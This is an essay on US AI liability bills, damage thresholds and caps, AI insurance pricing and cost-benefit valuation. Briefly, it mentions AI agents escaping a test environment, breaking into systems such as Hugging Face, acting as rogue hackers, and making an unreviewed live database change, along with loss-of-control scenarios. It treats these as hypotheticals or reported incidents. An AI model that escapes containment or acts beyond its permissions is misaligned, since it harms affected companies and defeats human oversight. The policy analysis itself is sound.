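The main US state laws on advanced AI set a threshold but no cap on damages. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. The governor later negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois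 has a similar law, SB 315, which also requires annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Two recent proposals use the same $1 billion figure. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would let the government block the release of some models (Ghaffary, 2026, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm (ARCH) Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm.

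| Law or proposal | People harmed | Money |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion of property damage or loss |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | 100 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property |
| Anthropic's draft | More than 50 killed or injured | Over $1 billion in damages |
| ARCH Act | 100 killed, or 500 seriously injured or ill | Over $1 billion of property damage in 12 months |

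The two columns imply an exchange rate between people and property. The ARCH Act equates 100 deaths or 500 injuries with $1 billion of damage, which works out to $10 million per death and $2 million per injury. California's law implies $20 million for each death or serious injury. These rates are probably accidental. SB 1047, the earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used $500 million, and no obvious estimate of harm explains the doubling to $1 billion. These definitions also don't adjust the $1 billion for inflation. After ten years of 3% inflation, it would be worth about $744 million in today's money, so smaller disasters would gradually start to count.

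Under these definitions, the leak of 5 million people's messages does not count toward the damage threshold in California or under the ARCH Act, because a message that strangers have read is not damaged property. This holds whether an economist values the loss of control at $0.4 billion or $2 billion. Leaving out non-market losses makes the thresholds more stable, since damaged buildings and machines are much easier to price. But an AI system could expose a whole country's medical records and stay below both thresholds if nobody was physically hurt.

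Even large losses in dollars may not qualify. The $5.4 billion estimate for the CrowdStrike outage consists of lost revenue and added expenses, and a lawyer could reasonably argue that a cancelled flight is not property damage. The original New York wording, which includes "rights in money", fits such losses better. The definition could therefore matter more than whether the true figure was $2 billion or $10 billion.

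### What the line switches on

How accurate an estimate has to be depends on what happens when someone crosses the threshold it sets. Under the Californian law, the harm threshold mostly defines which disasters developers have to plan for. Whether a company has these duties depends on the computing power used to build its models, and the stricter duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, which an accountant can look up. A developer that plans for billion-dollar disasters would do much the same planning if the harm threshold were $500 million or $2 billion, so even a large error in it would make little difference.

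Anthropic's draft requires more. According to Ghaffary, who cites Politico, it would let the government block a model that poses an imminent risk of harm above the threshold through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from human control. Officials would have to estimate the damage before it happened, as Lloyd's did for its hypothetical attack on payment systems. They would probably argue more about whether the danger was imminent than about whether it would cost $0.8 billion or $1.2 billion.

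The ARCH Act depends most heavily on valuation, since its threshold determines after the event whether the developer is strictly liable. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill (2026) stresses that victims would not have to prove a defect, a large advantage over an ordinary product liability claim. Victims would have that advantage after a disaster with $1.1 billion in property damage but not after one with $0.9 billion.

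How damage is counted matters here too, as it did for White Castle's fingerprint scans. The ARCH Act's threshold applies to total property damage over any 12 months, while California's applies to damage from a single incident. If an AI model caused 300 accidents in a year, each with $4 million in property damage, the $1.2 billion total would cross the ARCH Act's threshold, but each accident would fall far below California's.

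The ARCH Act also has a trigger with no dollar figure. It covers "significant disruption of critical infrastructure", or of any asset whose disruption would have a debilitating impact on the state's security, economic stability, public health or safety. This lets a non-market loss count without anyone pricing it. If nobody in the state could pay by card for a day, that might well qualify, and the court would not have to value shoppers' lost time. Lawyers would instead argue about what counts as "significant" or "debilitating". Losing a licensing portal for three days is probably not enough, but losing hospital booking systems for a week might be.

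The bill limits civil penalties, which the state attorney general can seek on top of victims' damages, to $5 million per violation. Oddly, it removes that limit for infrastructure disruption, the trigger that is hardest to measure.

A count would be more predictable than a dollar value or an adjective. It could be hours multiplied by people affected for an outage, or the number of people exposed for a leak. Legislators would still need a dollar value to choose the number. At the German court's €100 a person, $1 billion corresponds to about 9.4 million people, and at the €400 from *Bindl*, to about 2.4 million. But legislators would have to settle that fourfold difference only once, and courts would then only need to count people.

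### Bills without a threshold

Most of the other recent US proposals have neither a cap nor a threshold for harm. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue developers who failed to take reasonable care or sold a defective product. Its definition of harm covers financial and reputational injury, mental anguish and emotional distress, as well as death, injury and property damage. Victims of the invented leak would have a much better chance of compensation under this bill than under the EU directive.

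The bill leaves courts to value distress and reputational harm case by case. Unpriced losses would count, but victims and developers would have little idea in advance of how much they were worth. The bill also forbids developers to "unreasonably" limit their liability by contract. Software companies often write their own caps into their terms, so this rule could matter as much as any decision Congress makes about a statutory cap.

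A discussion draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn covers nearly the same losses, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). It would set statutory damages of up to $750,000 per work for unauthorised digital copies of a person's voice or likeness. A second model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would treat the most capable AI models as products under existing state law.

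Newer bills respond to AI agents that break into computer systems. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. The ARCH Act, by contrast, would reserve strict liability for catastrophes. A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. That liability would be criminal as well as civil, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

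The Trump administration opposes new safety rules but has supported liability under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "creators are liable for what they build and generate". But existing law may not cover AI agents. The main US hacking statute requires intent, which is hard to prove for an agent acting on its own, and Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, finds few precedents on whether the developer or the user should pay. Stanciuc also quotes a warning from Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, that an agent could commit what would be a crime if a person did it, and the law might hold nobody liable. In that case, nobody would have to pay damages, whichever valuation is correct.

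In November the administration partly changed course when its AI task force urged agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for at least 12 months, so that developers would report more incidents (Eastland 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). The proposal covers penalties from regulators, and victims could presumably still sue. It might improve later damage estimates, since researchers can't value incidents they never hear about.

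### Is a cap worth having?

The usual argument for a cap is that nobody will invest in or insure a business that could owe an unlimited sum. Insurers need a maximum because their funds are limited, and a company that knows its maximum can plan for it. In the 1950s, a Westinghouse vice president testified that the company would not build even a test reactor without protection from liability, and General Electric threatened to stop work on the first commercial plant.

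Those companies had an obvious reason to exaggerate. Welch points out that Switzerland, Japan, South Africa and West Germany all had nuclear reactors and unlimited liability for them. Their governments may have helped the industry in other ways, but a cap was evidently not essential everywhere. The argument for needing a cap seems even weaker for AI, because developers have already built and sold very capable models without one. It could become stronger if a few huge judgments drove investors away or smaller firms couldn't get insurance.

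The case against caps is that they weaken deterrence and amount to a subsidy. Representative Chet Holifield objected to Price-Anderson as an uneconomic subsidy in 1956, though Johnson reports that he later changed his mind because the industry had behaved responsibly. The yearly value of the subsidy is roughly

chance of the event × (H − C)

whenever H is above C. For the leak of 5 million people's messages, with a 2% yearly chance and a $0.3 billion cap, this comes to $2 million or $34 million a year, depending on the valuation. A legislature can thus choose a cap without a good estimate of harm, but it can't know how much the cap gives away.

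Who pays for the subsidy also matters. Under Price-Anderson, taxpayers originally backed most of the limit, and Congress would have to decide how to handle damages above today's limit. Tran doubts that public money should support AI in the same way, because AI's benefits to the public are less clear than those of vaccination or renewable energy. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, considers giving developers immunity in exchange for audits and transparency. Immunity is a cap of zero, so the audits would have to replace all the deterrence that lawsuits would have provided.

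Removing the cap doesn't restore full deterrence either, because a company can't pay more than it has. The real formula is

payment = the smallest of H, C and the company's assets

For a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer, even unlimited liability is in effect capped at what the developer owns. A developer with $100 billion would lose the same amount in a $200 billion disaster as in a $10 trillion one.

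Weil proposed a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a harm that the developer can pay for, but the incident could easily have gone much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophic risk that the developer took. In simplified form,

punitive damages = expected harm too large to pay for ÷ expected number of payable incidents

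Suppose a developer's models have a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm, and the developer could pay only $100 billion of it. The $9.9 trillion it could not pay has an expected value of $990 million a year. If there is a 10% chance each year of a smaller incident that reveals the same danger, the punitive damages for that incident should be $9.9 billion. The developer would then have a reason to prevent the catastrophe, even though nobody could collect full damages for it afterwards.

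If the leak of 5 million people's messages were such an incident, perhaps because the agent had escaped from its test environment, the developer would owe $10.3 billion at the low valuation and $11.9 billion at the high one. The two valuations of the leak differ fivefold, but the totals differ by only about 16%. However, the total now depends on the estimated chance of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 per year instead of 1 in 10,000, the punitive damages rise to $99 billion, nearly everything the developer has. An expert could probably defend either probability, and later evidence is unlikely to settle which is right.

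Weil's proposal serves deterrence better than any cap does, and it is hard to see what else would make a developer take account of harm beyond its assets. But judges would need to accept a figure even less certain than the survey values that Hausman called hopeless. They would also face a constitutional limit, because the US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. That limit would make the disputed value of the leak matter a great deal again. If punitive damages could be at most nine times the compensation, the $2 billion valuation would allow the full $9.9 billion, while the $0.4 billion valuation would allow only $3.6 billion unless the judges also counted harm that the victims could have suffered.

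## Can insurers price AI liability when losses have no market price?

An insurer needs to know what a court will order its customer to pay and how much of that the policy covers, and it has to guess how many victims will claim. It doesn't need to know what a private message is worth to the person who wrote it. Americans may want $80 a month for access to their data, but if German judges award people a single payment of €100 for losing control of their data, an insurer selling cover in Germany will use the €100.

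Disputes over valuation therefore affect insurers mainly through the law, since insurers need awards to be predictable but not necessarily correct. In the Facebook scraping case, an insurer that set its premiums after the Cologne ruling would have charged nothing for loss of control, then owed money for it once the Federal Court of Justice disagreed. An insurer that priced Illinois fingerprint claims before the 2024 amendment would have charged far too much.

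### Building a premium

A premium has four parts:

premium = expected claims + loading for uncertainty + cost of capital + expenses

Expected claims are the chance of an event times the average payout. The loading covers the possibility that this estimate is too low. Capital is the money an insurer keeps ready for bad years, and its investors want a return on it. Expenses include pay for staff and brokers.

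Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a serious leak, so it expects about ten leaks a year. Nobody knows whether courts will award $10 million or $100 million per leak, and the two seem equally likely. Courts will treat similar leaks alike, so either all the awards will be low or all of them will be high. To be careful, the insurer prices as if high awards had a 60% chance. Its investors want 10% a year on the capital that covers the gap between average and high claims. A policy limit is the most the insurer pays for one event, and it changes the yearly cost of each policy a great deal:

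| Per policy, $ a year | No limit | $25 million limit | $10 million limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims if awards are low | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected claims if awards are high | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 100,000 |
| Average of the two | 550,000 | 175,000 | 100,000 |
| Loading for uncertainty | 90,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
| Cost of capital | 45,000 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Expenses | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
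| Premium | 715,000 | 227,500 | 130,000 |

Without a limit, the tenfold uncertainty about awards passes straight into expected claims. A $25 million limit reduces it to a factor of 2.5, and a $10 million limit removes it. Selling more policies would make the number of leaks more predictable, but it wouldn't help with the size of the awards, because they all move together. (The table leaves out the capital needed for years with more than ten leaks.)

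An insurer can price a loss it can't value, as long as it limits what it pays. The customer then bears the uncertainty above that limit. If awards turn out to be $100 million, a company with a $10 million limit has to pay the other $90 million itself, and victims aren't compensated for whatever it can't pay.

### Which obstacle matters most?

Insurers often judge new risks by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. They include whether losses are random, how large and frequent they are, and whether the customer knows much more about the risk than the insurer does. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's own think tank, applied the criteria to generative AI in 2025 and found that it failed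 three outright. The paper's main discussion lists these as the largest possible loss, the average loss and the customer's better information, but its key judgments list loss frequency instead of average loss.

Behind these criteria are several separate problems, and disputed valuation is only one of them.

**Insurers have few recorded AI losses to work from.** A Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 people in the London market found that most answers rested on opinion instead of data. Databases of AI incidents are a possible substitute, but few of their entries report a financial or market response. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort the responses reported after 9,705 incidents in three such databases. Of the 6,893 entries that the model classified, 12.6% to 15.8% included a financial or market response, depending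 on the database. The share falls to roughly 9% to 11% if entries with no classified response are also counted.

The category includes compensation and settlements, but also companies' decisions to stop selling a product and some responses that were only announced, so this figure isn't the share of incidents in which somebody paid. Journalists are more likely to cover an incident that ends in a payment, which pushes the figure up. But the team read only one article per entry, usually the earliest, and a court may take years to award anything, which pushes it down. An insurer would in any case need the number of claims per policy and the dollars per claim, which can't be derived from counts of news articles.

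**Shifting legal rules.** Courts and legislatures may change who pays as well as how much. The proposed US laws on AI agents range from ordinary negligence to holding developers liable even if they took reasonable care. The cumulative number of US lawsuits involving generative AI grew 978% from 2021 to 2025, according to data from the AI insurer Testudo cited by CSIS, but a lawsuit filed last year usually hasn't produced an award yet.

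**Many claims at once.** Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that over 80% of deployments depend on just three model providers. A fault in one of those models could cause losses at thousands of companies in the same week. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, prove that selling more policies can't remove this risk. If a shared failure happens with probability q in a year, then however many policies an insurer sells, the average claim keeps a standard deviation of

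√(q × (1 − q)) × (average claim in a failure year − average claim in a normal year)

Suppose the average claim per policy is $1,000 in a normal year and $100,000 in a year when a shared model fails, which has a 1% chance of happening. Expected claims are $1,990 per policy, but the standard deviation of the average claim stays at about $9,850 however many policies the insurer sells. With 10,000 policies, the insurer expects to pay about $20 million a year but would owe $1 billion in a year when the model fails. The insurer would face the same risk if every loss had a market price.

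CSIS illustrates the problem of estimating an average loss with four cases: C$812 for a wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot, $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It treats these as one kind of failure, but they have little in common, which explains much of the range. Only the defamation case is mainly about a loss without a market price, and the $110 million is the amount claimed, so it is not yet known what a court would decide.

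A rough calculation shows how much valuation can add to the uncertainty in expected claims. For an AI leak in Germany, suppose the yearly chance is uncertain by a factor of 10, the share of victims who claim by a factor of 5, and the award per victim by a factor of 4. The last factor matches the gap between the €100 for scraping and the €400 in *Bindl*. If the errors are independent, expected claims are uncertain by a factor of about 23 in each direction. Fixing the award by law would reduce that factor to about 17, while learning the yearly chance would reduce it to about 8.

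Where courts have given no guidance, valuation can be the main source of pricing uncertainty. If the award were uncertain by a factor of 50 instead of 4, the combined uncertainty would be a factor of about 120. Awards for the distress of someone whom a chatbot encouraged to harm themselves may well be this uncertain. But a policy limit contains the problem quite effectively, as the table shows, and one ruling by a high court can settle the valuation question for every policy, though it can't resolve how often agents will go wrong. For most AI liability, disputed valuation makes a difficult pricing problem moderately worse, and victims have more reason to worry about it than insurers do.

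### What insurers have withdrawn

Most business policies were written before companies used generative AI and don't mention it, so insurers may have to pay for AI losses they never charged for. Insurers call this silent cover. Trout and colleagues think the vast majority of the risk from AI agents falls under such policies.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI damages from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, publishes standard policy wording that many US insurers use. Its exclusion of generative AI from general liability policies took effect on January 1, 2026, and in July Verisk confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed requests in 2026 to exclude AI damages, and cites an April report by the news site The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests.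 Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, counts 2,369 exclusion records for generative AI in force.

None of these figures measures how many companies have lost cover. A regulator's approval only permits an insurer to use an exclusion, and AIG got permission but said it had no current plans to use it. The wording of exclusions can also be very broad. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover even if the plaintiff wrongly blamed an AI system. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) predicts disputes over such clauses. The head of Marsh, an insurance broker that earns money by selling cover, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

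Other insurers still cover AI losses under their cyber and professional policies but add a sublimit, a lower maximum for one type of loss. A $10 million cyber policy might pay at most $500,000 if an AI system caused the breach. Coverage can also depend on a policy's definitions. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a review with input from about 700 security chiefs advised companies to check how their policies define a "user", because a rogue agent may not count as one.

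CSIS reproduces a Geneva Association table that matches 14 AI risks with eight types of business insurance and marks about 80% of the 112 combinations "excluded". A share that high is possible even when every risk is insured, because companies buy different policies for different risks. If each of the 14 risks were fully covered by exactly one type of policy, 98 of the 112 combinations, or 87.5%, would still be excluded. The table's rows are more useful than the total because they show where coverage remains. Cyber policies still cover privacy breaches involving AI, general and product liability policies cover injuries and damage to physical property, and employment policies cover discrimination by hiring tools.

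### What specialists sell

A company that wants explicit AI cover can buy it, within limits. According to CSIS, specialist policies differ mainly in what makes them pay:

- Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, pays when a model's accuracy or error rate is worse than a level agreed in advance.
- Armilla AI covers poor performance, false outputs and breaches of regulations, up to $25 million per customer.
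- Testudo pays when somebody makes a legal claim over generative AI during the policy period.
- AXA XL covers poisoned training data, infringed usage rights and violations of the EU's AI Act, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models. A firm that simply uses ChatGPT gets nothing from it.
- The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) covers up to $50 million per customer.

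Better-known insurers are joining them. CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September, after Beazley made a similar move (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). A start-up called Harbor plans to monitor a company's agents, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026). Snape (2026) points out in *Does AI need its own insurance market?* that much of the exposure still spans older types of policy.

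These policies cover nearly all non-physical harm, but most of that harm already has a dollar figure, such as a legal bill or a fall in a model's accuracy that the contract has priced. The People's Insurance Company of China comes closer to covering non-market losses with a trial policy for AI content that infringes someone's portrait rights or harms their reputation. Even under that policy, the insurer pays because its customer is legally liable. Someone whose chat logs leak gets paid only if a court recognises the loss and the company's policy doesn't exclude it.

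The largest developers need much more cover than $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million, a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for that settlement, and the company warns in its filing to go public that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent company. A captive can organise a company's savings, but it adds no outside money unless it buys reinsurance. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the last 12 months of fees, so a firm that pays OpenAI $100,000 a year and suffers a $5 million loss would have to absorb most of it or insure it elsewhere.

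### Pricing an agent from its logs

Xu and colleagues suggest pricing each task from the log of what the agent did. Fixed rules score every action, mostly by how hard it is to undo, so that reading a file scores zero and permanently deleting one scores close to the maximum. The scores give a chance of failure, and the customer's assets determine how much a failure would cost. The premium is then

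premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × average loss in the worst 5% of cases

where θ is an ordinary loading and λ is the charge for holding capital against very bad outcomes.

In the paper's worked example, an agent repairs some code and then changes a live database without a trial run. The model puts the chance of failure at 22.1% and the cost of a failure at $29,200, so the expected loss is $6,453. With θ at 0.05, λ at 0.3 and a $50 fee, the premium is $12,324. This seems too low, because the paper uses $18,327 as the average cost of the worst 5% of outcomes. Failures make up 22.1% of outcomes, so the worst 5% must all be failures, and their average cost should be at least $29,200. Using $29,200 raises the premium to about $15,600. Either premium is far too high for a routine repair, and it would make more sense to have someone check the database change first, which the model estimates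 would cost a typical coding company $80.

The dollar losses are assumptions, since insurers have no history of agent claims to share. Xu and colleagues compared the scale of their assumptions with 31 public events, from the $812 Air Canada case to a $2.3 billion cyberattack on Change Healthcare. They then tested the method in several ways:

- In 25,000 simulated tasks, it cut the average pricing error from $17,700, for one flat price per product, to $569. But the simulation also supplied the "true" losses, so this shows only that the method can recover what the simulation assumed.
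- On 1,000 real logs from coding agents, stopping the riskiest tasks for review cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. The actions were real, but the model supplied the dollar losses.
- An expert review accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged. For only 53.7% of the tasks did it fully endorse the reasoning behind the loss, with partial endorsement for the rest.
- In simulated portfolios with λ at 0.3, premiums covered claims and costs only 23.8% of the time. Raising λ to 1 increased this to 79.8%, but fewer customers would then buy.

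The evidence for the ranking of tasks by danger is decent, which helps anyone deciding what to review, but the evidence for the price of any given task is weak. The method also requires an agent with a fixed job and limited permissions. The 31 events include privacy settlements such as Equifax's $575 million, so for non-market losses the scale reflects what lawyers agreed the company would pay. An insurer needs that figure, but it doesn't measure what the victims lost.

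### A mutual for the largest losses

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether insurance could make AI developers more careful. Insurance normally makes companies less careful, because they have less to lose from an accident. Trout first asks whether companies were taking too little care before they bought insurance, for example because a catastrophe would cost more than they own, and then whether insurers have the means and the motive to monitor them.

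By this test, insurance could do the most good for catastrophic risks at the leading AI developers, but probably not by itself. Trout suggests requiring them to insure such risks, preferably with a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. The requirement would not cover routine losses, and a developer could not meet it with a captive alone. If five developers owned a mutual and shared its losses equally, each would pay a fifth of the cost of a rival's disaster, so all five would have reason to want strict inspections. But they may not like having their competitors' money depend on what inspectors find in their laboratories.

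The article builds its case from economic theory and past examples of insurance. It doesn't estimate a dollar loss from AI or test the effect of a mutual. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, though he says the company didn't fund the research.

In the 2026 report, Trout and colleagues argue that companies using AI agents could buy cover "towers" worth billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. A tower is a stack of policies in which each layer starts to pay when the one below runs out. At AIUC's current maximum of $50 million per layer, a $1 billion tower would need 20 layers. Trout and colleagues think even these towers would not be enough for societal-scale disasters, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure or the loss of control over an AI system. For those, they suggest a developers' mutual, special liability rules, government backstops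 and catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster happens.

They put the direct damage from a disaster at about $100 billion, which could erase several trillion dollars of output if insurers panicked and withdrew cover elsewhere. Like Lloyd's hypothetical attack on payment systems, this is a scenario, not an estimate from claims. An appendix compares an index of AI incidents with one of AI usage, which could eventually help estimate how often incidents occur, but not what they cost.

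The report also gives a good reason not to wait for better claims data. The length of the tasks that agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. At that rate, an insurer that collected claims for three years would be using them to price agents that can complete tasks 512 times as long as when it started. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to test agents directly and use the scores to set prices.

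### Unpriceable, or early cyber insurance again?

The exclusions may mean that private insurers can't price AI risk. They can't see which models their customers use or how carefully they use them, they have little claims data, and one faulty model could bankrupt them. The coverage limits are consistent with this, since even specialists stop at $50 million. Trout and colleagues, who are about as optimistic as anyone in the field, advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses from the failure of an upstream model provider.

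Insurers may instead be excluding AI from old policies in order to sell AI cover separately, as they did with cyber risk. The first cyber policies appeared in the late 1990s and covered little. Insurers then excluded digital losses from general liability policies while a specialist market developed. After large breaches between 2013 and 2017 gave insurers claims data, cyber insurance became an ordinary product worth billions of dollars a year. The new AI policies look like the start of the same process, and there seems to be demand for them. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than 90% wanted AI cover and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. However, this was also a stated-preference survey, so respondents did not have to pay the amounts they stated.

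But cyber insurance took around 20 years to mature, and AI is changing faster. Erin Kenneally, whose company hopes to sell insurers the evidence for pricing AI, says in Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (2026) that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* warns that the approach that worked for cyber may not work for AI. CSIS's reason is that a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software, while a faulty AI model could fail everywhere. The difference is smaller than CSIS suggests, since NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage each hit many companies at once, and cyber insurance survived both.

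Even if insurers succeed, they may not do much to protect anyone else. According to CSIS, a study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price, asked few hard questions about security and paid ransoms that may have financed more attacks.

The cyber comparison is probably right for ordinary losses at single companies, such as a leak or a bad hiring tool, where a policy limit keeps each claim manageable. For the simultaneous failure of a widely used model, the pessimists seem closer to the truth, and governments may have to cover the top layer of losses, as they have for terrorism and nuclear accidents. If insurers start to offer higher limits and cover upstream failures, that would be good evidence against the pessimists.

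### Fixed payouts

An insurer can also avoid valuing the loss by agreeing on a payout in advance. This is often called parametric insurance: a measurement triggers a fixed sum, regardless of how much the customer lost. The aiSure policy works partly this way, because it depends on a measured error rate.

Suppose the licensing office from the first section buys a policy that pays $1,000 for every hour its portal is down after the first six. A three-day outage lasts 72 hours, so the office receives $66,000 within days, without hiring an expert. That roughly matches its loss, which is $72,000 in fees less whatever it saved on running costs. The policy pays nothing to the portal's users, who lost another $54,000 in consumer surplus.

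The payout won't always match the loss so closely. The policy pays as much for an hour at night as for one at noon, and it pays nothing if the portal stays up but rejects valid applications for three weeks. Insurers call this mismatch basis risk. A more detailed trigger can reduce it, but then the parties argue about whether the trigger was met. Fixed payouts also don't stop claims from arriving together. If 10,000 offices had the same policy and relied on the same AI model, a three-day failure would cost the insurer $660 million, but the insurer could calculate that sum in advance and decide whether it had the capital to cover it.

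A leak could also have a fixed payout, say $100 to each person whose messages investigators find online. Paying all 100,000 people in the hypothetical leak would total $10 million. The insurer would need to estimate only how often leaks happen and how many people they expose. Someone would still have to choose the amount, and $100 would be too much for a question about office hours and too little for a confession to a therapist. People whose leaked messages are never discovered would receive nothing.

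## Can cost-benefit rules for AI rest on such figures?

Cost-benefit rules for AI can often rest on such figures because, as the first section noted, a regulator usually needs to know only whether benefits exceed costs, though sometimes it also has to rank a few options. A very rough figure can be enough to answer either question, and greater precision doesn't guarantee an answer.

Suppose two AI rules each cost companies $50 million a year. Analysts estimate the annual benefit of the first at between $100 million and $10 billion, and of the second at between $45 million and $55 million. The first estimate is enough to justify the rule, despite its hundredfold range, because even the low end is twice the cost. The second doesn't settle whether the benefit exceeds the cost, but a wrong decision would lose at most $5 million a year. The difficult cases are those with a wide range that includes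 the cost.

Ranking rules works in a similar way. Suppose a light rule costs $20 million a year and keeps 1 million people's records from leaking, while a strict rule costs $60 million and protects 1.5 million people. The light rule is worth having if protecting one person's records is worth more than $20. The strict rule is better only above $80, because its extra $40 million protects just 500,000 more people. The strict rule is therefore better at both the German court's €100 and the Illinois law's $1,000, although they differ about ninefold, while the light rule is better at $50.

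### What a ton of carbon costs

The social cost of carbon is the estimated damage, in dollars, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. US agencies have used it to justify limits on emissions from cars, power plants and factories. Analysts project the warming that an extra ton causes, translate it into damage to things like crops, health and property, and discount each year's damage to today:

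value today = damage in year t ÷ (1 + r)^t

At a discount rate of 2%, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as $138 today. At 3% it counts as $52, and at 7% as $1.15.

The official value has changed with almost every administration. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, gives the early figures, and news reports by Lisa Friedman and by Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, give most of the later ones:

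| Period | $ per ton | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | about 23 (range 6 to 66) | First government-wide value |
| 2013 | about 36 | Newer versions of the damage models |
| Later Obama years | 42 | Mostly inflation and a later emission year |
| First Trump administration | under 5 | Only US damage counted, and a 7% discount rate added |
| Biden, from 2021 | 51 | Worldwide damage counted again |
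| Biden, from 2023 | 190 | A discount rate of about 2% and new damage models |
| Second Trump administration | none | Agencies told to stop using it |

The values are in the prices of different years, but inflation explains little of why the highest is more than 38 times the lowest. Much of the gap comes from whether an estimate counts damage worldwide or only in the United States. If a tenth of the damage from a ton of emissions falls inside the United States, counting only that part reduces $42 to $4.20. Either choice is defensible, since Americans pay for American rules, but other countries are more likely to cut their own emissions if the United States counts the harm it does to them.

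The rise from $51 to $190 is easier to break down because the government published values at several discount rates. At 2.5%, the old method gave $76 and the new one $120, so the new models raised the value about 1.6 times. Lowering the rate from 3% to 2% accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.4. The discount rate therefore produced roughly two-thirds of the increase on a logarithmic scale, and climate measurements cannot determine what that rate should be.

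Suppose a rule cuts emissions by 10 million tons a year at a cost of $600 million, or $60 a ton. The rule fails if the damage from emissions is valued at $42 a ton, but at $190 its benefits are more than three times its costs. A rule that costs 50 cents a ton passes at every dollar value in the table, and one that costs $300 a ton fails at all of them.

In 2025 the administration dropped the number. Clark's (2025) memo to agencies, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, repeated President Trump's finding that the calculation has logical deficiencies and a poor scientific basis. Agencies may now put a dollar value on climate damage only where a statute plainly requires it. Even then, according to Argus Media, they should do the minimum and count only domestic effects, because the budget office considers the uncertainties too great.

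The damage estimates are uncertain, but leaving the damage out values it at zero, which is outside even the wide range that officials gave in 2010. The EPA soon applied the new policy. Chemnick (2025), in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*, reports that the agency's proposal to repeal limits on power plants put no dollar figure on the extra warming.

Dropping the metric didn't give a clear result either. When Trump announced the repeal of vehicle emission standards in February 2026, he said it would save $1.3 trillion. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says Climate Repeal Saves $1.3 Trillion. EPA Math Differs* (2026), the official analysis put the costs of the repeal at hundreds of billions of dollars to more than $1.4 trillion. Whether the repeal has a net benefit or a net cost therefore depends on which case one picks.

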